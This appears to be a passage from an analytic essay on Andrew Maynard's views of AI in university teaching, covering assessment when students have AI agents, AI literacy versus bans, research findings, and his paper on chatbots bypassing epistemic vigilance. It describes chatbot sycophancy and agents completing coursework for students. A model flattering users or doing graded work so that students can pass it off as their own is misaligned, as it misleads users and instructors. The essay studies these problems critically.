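Suppose, for illustration, that half of a class has learned the material, and that 80% of those students would hand in a transcript full of good questions, compared with 20% of the rest. An instructor who sees a good transcript can then be 80% sure that the student has learned the material, up from 50%. If agents let the other students hand in good transcripts at the same 80% rate, the figure stays at 50%, because a good transcript no longer helps the instructor tell the two groups apart.

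The proofs from the 2023 course have the same weakness. An agent can take the screenshots, write the critique and draft a script for the video. These proofs were useful as evidence largely because they took effort to fake, and an agent removes most of that effort. Maynard's *AI Foundations* is on the platform where Kurban ran the test, and other learners grade its assignments.

Maynard discussed agents with Mishra on his podcast in August 2025, about five months before Mishra wrote about Kurban's test. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Unpacking Agentic AI in Education* says the episode covers what agentic AI "does and doesn't mean in education", but gives no way to grade a student who has an agent. The initiative, which Maynard founded, is generally wary of measurement, and its *Explore our work with AI* lists "transformed students" among outcomes that are "structurally resistant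 to measurement". That may be true of a course's effect on someone's life, but a university still has to decide which students pass.

### Oral and supervised assessment

An oral exam deals with the agent problem because the examiner can ask a question that nobody has prepared for. Dana could explain why the date of the tariff matters, but Luis probably couldn't. However, ten minutes with each of 72 students takes 12 hours, not counting scheduling, which is a lot for a one-credit course. Angelo State University, in Texas, suggests class-wide discussions, which take less time but make it easy for a quiet student to go unexamined.

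Angelo State also suggests handwritten work in class, and calls for a return to blue books, the booklets that American students use for written exams, came up in the podcast with Kurban. Supervised writing is good evidence of what a student can do without AI, but not of whether they use AI well, which was the point of Maynard's course. It also doesn't suit online students who never come to campus.

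A supervised session with a chatbot would come closer to what Maynard wants. Students could spend half an hour in an exam room questioning a flawed answer, on a university computer that records the conversation and runs no other AI. The instructor would know who had typed the questions, so the transcript would again be worth reading.

Universities probably can't do this for every assignment. In *The AI Wolf That Education Must Face*, Watkins cannot imagine future students facing all the obstacles that many educators have added since AI arrived to check what students know. A university could supervise the few assessments it uses to certify skills and treat the rest of the coursework as practice, for which a screenshot may be enough proof.

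## AI literacy as an alternative to bans

Maynard has made the case for teaching students about generative AI, instead of banning it, in several years of interviews and posts. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Graduates will need to use these tools at work.
2. Teachers can teach students to use them well.
3. Many educators have an outdated picture of what the tools do, and the rules they write go wrong as a result.
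4. Universities therefore owe students instruction in AI.

Maynard stated the first premise in 2023, when he said graduates would need to know how to use ChatGPT, and he assumed the second in his prompt-writing course. He stated the third in December 2024, writing in *Are educators falling behind the AI curve?* that colleagues who asked him about students and AI often had a picture of it "18 months and a lifetime out of date". He admitted that he was exaggerating, but he thought the gap was widening at a frightening rate and affected everything from one instructor's teaching to a university's rules on misuse.

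The conclusion also depends on the premise that students won't learn these skills well enough on their own, which Maynard doesn't defend in these pieces. Graduates need to use email at work too, but few people think universities are obliged to offer a course in it.

### How far Maynard's opposition to bans goes

In 2023 Maynard told The State Press that he was a strong advocate of using AI to improve learning and make it available to more people, "all while being very aware of the potential pitfalls".

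The limits are clearer in *ChatGPT in the Classroom*, a set of answers for instructors from March 2023. In it, Maynard, Maierson and colleagues (2023) suggested telling students not to let ChatGPT complete assignments for them and not to use it in high-stakes exams. They doubted that one policy could fit every class, and their three sample syllabus statements ranged from a stern warning about misconduct to a requirement to use AI. Four people and ChatGPT contributed to it, so not every line is Maynard's own view. But he compiled it, and he also kept ChatGPT out of particular exercises in his summer course.

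The same document compares ChatGPT to a calculator that solves equations. Such a tool can free students who know the basics to do more advanced work, but it can also stop other students from ever learning them, which is a good reason to keep AI out of some introductory courses.

Maynard told The State Press that he wouldn't penalise a student if there were even a 2% possibility that detection software was wrong, and that he would rather "change my whole approach to learning". According to the same article, he and two ASU colleagues thought that neither a complete ban nor moving writing into the classroom was feasible or advisable. He does, however, accept limits that an instructor sets for a particular exercise.

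Teaching AI literacy doesn't depend on letting students write with AI. In Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues' *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), a forum of 15 scholars and administrators, Jane Rosenzweig describes a first-year writing seminar about AI. She says it isn't a course about writing with AI. For the first assignment, students explain how LLMs work to an imaginary audience, such as doctors, eighth graders or René Descartes.

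### Objections about work and learning

In the same forum, Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of LLMs, attacks the premise about work. Bender writes that universities are hearing from all sides that prompt engineering is an essential skill for staying competitive, and attributes this message to technology companies desperate to recover their investment. Bender also accuses administrators and some faculty of "singing the companies' advertising jingles for them". ASU, with its OpenAI agreement and prompt engineering courses, is an obvious example of what Bender describes.

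A company's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. Bender also says that no scientific breakthrough is behind the message, a position that is hard to maintain now that an AI agent can complete a whole online course. But a powerful tool doesn't necessarily require a university course, and hiring figures since 2023 only partly support the idea that most graduates need one.

Bender's title, "Chatbots Are Antithetical to Learning", is a more serious challenge, because it implies that teaching with chatbots defeats its own purpose. Psychologists have some evidence on this. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, discuss findings that handing mental work to AI can keep people from acquiring skills and weaken skills they already have. They add that the risk depends on how people use AI, and basic cognitive abilities may be less affected than particular skills.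 If they are right, Bender's title is too sweeping. Students get little writing practice when they ask a chatbot for a finished essay, but they may get more practice than before if they ask it for practice questions and answer them.

The State Press (2026) published a worrying account of how this is going at ASU. Chaurasia told the newspaper it was good that students were getting better at writing prompts, but said that most of them then copied and pasted the output. The article also quotes a claim that some final-year computer science students can't write a single line of code. These are anecdotes, but they describe students who can already do what a prompting course teaches and still lack the skill their degree is supposed to certify.

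The history of technology in schools gives another reason for caution. Peru gave laptops to children in rural primary schools, and a randomised evaluation by Cristia and colleagues found no improvement in mathematics or language after about 15 months. Schools have also taught digital skills badly. For years, many teachers gave students checklists for judging websites by features such as the domain name. Wineburg and McGrew found that professional fact-checkers judged websites better than historians and Stanford undergraduates did, because the fact-checkers quickly left an unfamiliar site to see what other sources said about it. Justin Reich's essay in The Chronicle of Higher Education is titled *Stop Pretending You Know How to Teach AI*, and the website checklists show why someone might say that.

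Moving slowly also has drawbacks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who also contributed to the forum, had to use tables of logarithms at school in India long after calculators were normal elsewhere. Narayanan wants universities to separate the essential skills in each subject from the incidental ones, and to let students use AI for the latter. This distinction seems a better guide than a general preference for speed or caution, although teachers will often disagree about which skills are essential.

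### What follows from an outdated picture of AI

Yascha Mounk, another contributor to the forum, shares Maynard's view that educators underestimate AI. He writes that many academics have persuaded themselves that flaws such as made-up facts make chatbots far less competent at academic tasks than they are.

Maynard's own guidance shows how quickly advice goes out of date. In March 2023, he suggested in the classroom document that instructors try OpenAI's tool for detecting AI-written text, alongside other methods. By July he was refusing to rely on detectors. According to Future of Being Human, he didn't update the document until early 2025, after what he called two years of procrastinating, and did so partly because he couldn't find anything better.

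If rules date this fast, so do lessons, especially lessons about the features of a particular chatbot.

Understanding AI better does not always lead to more permissive rules. An instructor who thinks ChatGPT writes poor essays may see no harm in setting a take-home essay, but may sensibly switch to a supervised exam after learning what current models can do. Maynard's third premise therefore supports informed rules, some of which will be stricter.

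### What students need besides prompting

In the summary of a March 2024 post, Maynard disagreed with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that we have no idea what to teach young people to prepare them for the future. A week later, he wrote about how universities should teach and asked whether they were putting undergraduates in playpens when students needed playgrounds.

He applied this metaphor to AI the following year in Future of Being Human's *AI in Higher Education*, crediting Mitch Resnick at MIT and the work of Marina Umaschi Bers. A playpen keeps a child safe by leaving very little to do, while a playground has things to climb and some risk of falling off. Maynard warned that universities restrict students' curiosity, experimentation and hands-on experience "at our peril". He also argued that AI can't be treated as just another technology to teach students about, because advanced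 models increasingly simulate abilities that define us, such as thinking, reasoning and solving problems.

The playground metaphor works best where mistakes do little harm. A nursing student can learn a lot by arguing with a chatbot about an imaginary patient, but shouldn't experiment when treating a real one. Beginners may also need more structure than a playground offers, since they can't yet tell which experiments are productive.

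Maynard himself had doubts about the pace of adoption. In May 2024 he asked whether generative AI in education was more of a BlackBerry or an iPhone. In his summary, he noted a rush to put the technology into every aspect of education, from school to university, and questioned whether it was mature enough. BlackBerry phones were standard in many offices before the iPhone and its imitators displaced them, so the comparison is a useful warning to anyone designing a course around one product. In a podcast episode listed in Future of Being Human's *Education*, Maynard and Sean Leahy also discuss what could happen if people overpromise on AI.

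Maynard's broadest statement is *The future of being human* (2025), an essay for the Yidan Prize, an international education award. In it, he asks what makes us human, how people can create value when intelligence is "free", and how education can equip future generations to create value that has meaning for them. He recognizes that models cost money to build and run, but by "free" he means that anyone with a smartphone and an internet connection can get help that could far exceed what human educators offer. He concludes that universities need to reconsider which skills students will need and what teachers are for, and he wants places of learning that combine human and artificial intelligence.

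These are good questions, but a university would still have to decide what to put in a syllabus. The idea of free intelligence also leaves out the time needed to check an answer, which may be an hour even if the answer took only a second to produce.

### Evidence from autumn 2026

A report from MIT warned that AI is causing "cognitive surrender", according to The Star's *An MIT report warns AI is causing ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026). The phrase seems to mean that people adopt a machine's answer instead of working one out. The article describes university leaders as divided over how to respond, which can confuse students. The warning adds to the worry about offloading thinking to AI, but a university would need different evidence to know whether a ban or a course would work better.

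In fall 2025, 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland took part in a randomised trial of the university's Virtual Study Assistant, a tutor built on OpenAI's technology that answers questions mainly from course materials. Palmer (2026) reported in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that access to the assistant slightly reduced final grades and participation in the online course system. Only about 15% of the students with access used it.

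Because few students used the assistant, a small average effect could hide a larger one among users. If the assistant changed each user's grade by 2 points out of 100 and affected nobody else, the average grade for everyone with access would move by only 0.3 points. Students could also use other AI tools, so the trial didn't compare learning with AI to learning without it.

The trial's main limitation for Maynard's argument is that it tested access to a tool, whereas he is arguing for instruction. The result does count against the idea that a university can improve learning simply by giving everyone a chatbot. Jennifer King Rice, Maryland's provost, said similarly that the university needed to understand how to support such tools "rather than simply turning this on".

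In November, the Compass Collaborative, a research group at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, released the AI Guidance by Age matrix, a guide based on more than 5,000 studies in human development, education and psychology. Users choose a role, an area of development and an age range, and get advice on where AI may help or hinder learning and how to design assessments. For language and literacy at ages 18 to 25, for example, the matrix may recommend AI for broadening what people read or preparing them for a hard text, but not for composing (Palmer, 2026, *New AI Learning Matrix Brings Nuance to ‘Wild West’ Moment*).

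Much of the research behind the matrix is older than generative AI, so the matrix mostly applies what psychologists know about learning to a tool they hadn't studied. Even 5,000 such studies can't show that students who follow the advice learn more. Palmer writes that there is still no research-backed consensus on how college students should use generative AI. The matrix is still a sensible argument for setting rules by task and learner, which neither a university-wide ban nor general permission can do.

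### The Cognitive Trojan Horse

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, is Maynard's most substantial work on what can go wrong. It starts from epistemic vigilance, the mental checks people use to decide whether to believe what they are told. In the theory he uses, from Sperber and colleagues, people check a message for reasons to doubt it as they take it in, such as hesitation, inconsistency or a motive to mislead, and tend to accept it by default if they find none.

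Maynard hypothesizes that chatbots may get past these checks without deceiving anyone. Their fluency and helpfulness are real, but don't tell us what the same qualities would tell us about a person. He calls these qualities "honest non-signals".

| Feature | What it often indicates in a person | Why it indicates less in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Organised knowledge of the subject | False statements come out just as smoothly |
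| Warmth | Willingness to spend time and effort | Friendliness costs the model nothing |
| No visible self-interest | No motive to mislead | The model has no stake, though its maker may |
| A tailored answer | Careful attention to the problem | Tailoring takes almost no extra effort |

In an example from the 2023 classroom document, someone asked ChatGPT why Michael Crow, ASU's president, was so interested in bees. ChatGPT replied that Crow saw bees as a model of collective intelligence and had championed a "Bee Campus" programme. Crow responded, "This logic isn't coming from me", though he could see how the chatbot had made the connections. The reply reads as smoothly as a true one, without the hesitation a person might show when making something up.

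The paper describes two other ways chatbots can bypass users' vigilance. Users may rely on a chatbot to judge whether an argument is good or a source is trustworthy, as well as to find information. Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear. Companies train them partly on human ratings, and raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

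Accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem because people carry habits from one subject to another. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 1 in 100 everyday questions and 1 in 5 questions about an obscure area of law. Someone who stops checking its everyday answers will rarely be misled, but if they stop checking its legal answers too, they will accept a false one about a fifth of the time.

Maynard also suggests that even a perfectly accurate AI could pose a risk because of what people stop doing when they use it. This claim is harder to accept, since trusting a source that is always right isn't a mistake. The harm would have to come from losing the ability to judge other sources. Maynard acknowledges that bypassing people's vigilance can be harmless or even useful, such as when a patient far from any doctor gets sound health advice.

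### Which parts have evidence behind them

People tend to find easily processed statements more believable. This effect is well established, and Fazio and colleagues, whom Maynard cites, found that it can occur even when people know better. Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in chatbots. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites research in which fluent LLM responses often made people less vigilant.

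Other evidence is less direct. Maynard opens with an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. He says it found that AI-generated messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. As he points out, it measured short-term changes of opinion on specific topics, and persuasion isn't the same as a lasting loss of judgement. He also cites Gerlich's study of 666 people, in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Heavy use may weaken critical thinking, or people who think less critically may use AI more.

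When Maynard wrote *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), nobody had directly tested its whole hypothesis, and he describes the paper as a source of hypotheses, not a confirmation of one. His most surprising suggestion, that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, is speculative, and the abstract of the paper's second version still presents it that way. Such users spend more time with AI, may be overconfident about spotting its errors, and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. A programmer might catch every invented function name and still not notice that the chatbot has narrowed the choice of solutions. But Maynard grants that experience could make these users better judges.

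### Whether teaching can restore vigilance

If Maynard is right, some literacy teaching could backfire, since a certificate in prompting might give students the confidence that makes them check less. The paper also cites research in which the fluency effect persisted despite explicit warnings, so telling students to distrust polished prose may not be enough.

RACCCA, the checklist from the 2023 course, has a related weakness. Clarity and coherence are similar to fluency, so a student who scores them first may be inclined to trust the answer before checking its accuracy. It would be safer to check accuracy first, against a source outside the chat.

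Asking a chatbot to admit its faults is no substitute for AI literacy. Mishra (2026) points out in *Honest Non-Signals* that when a user accuses a chatbot of doing something wrong, an apology is just the likely next text. It reveals little about how the model produced the first answer.

Maynard proposes "vigilance literacy", which means recognising when one's reactions to AI may be misleading and understanding why. He has some grounds for hope, since vigilance is partly learned and people became more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. He also expects less danger when people get clear feedback about errors, compare several sources, or know the subject well. A teacher could create the first two conditions by having students write their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, compare both with a textbook, and find out which errors they missed.

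Subject knowledge takes longer to acquire, and students may need to do much of that learning without AI. The paper therefore gives Maynard a reason to support some restrictions as part of AI literacy.

An experiment could test whether explicit training improves vigilance towards AI, a question raised in the paper. Researchers could give trained and untrained students 20 polished answers, 5 of them false. A student who rejected all 20 would catch every error but also reject 15 true answers, so the score would have to reward telling true from false. The test should come weeks after the course and look like an ordinary assignment, because students who know they are looking for errors will check more carefully than usual.
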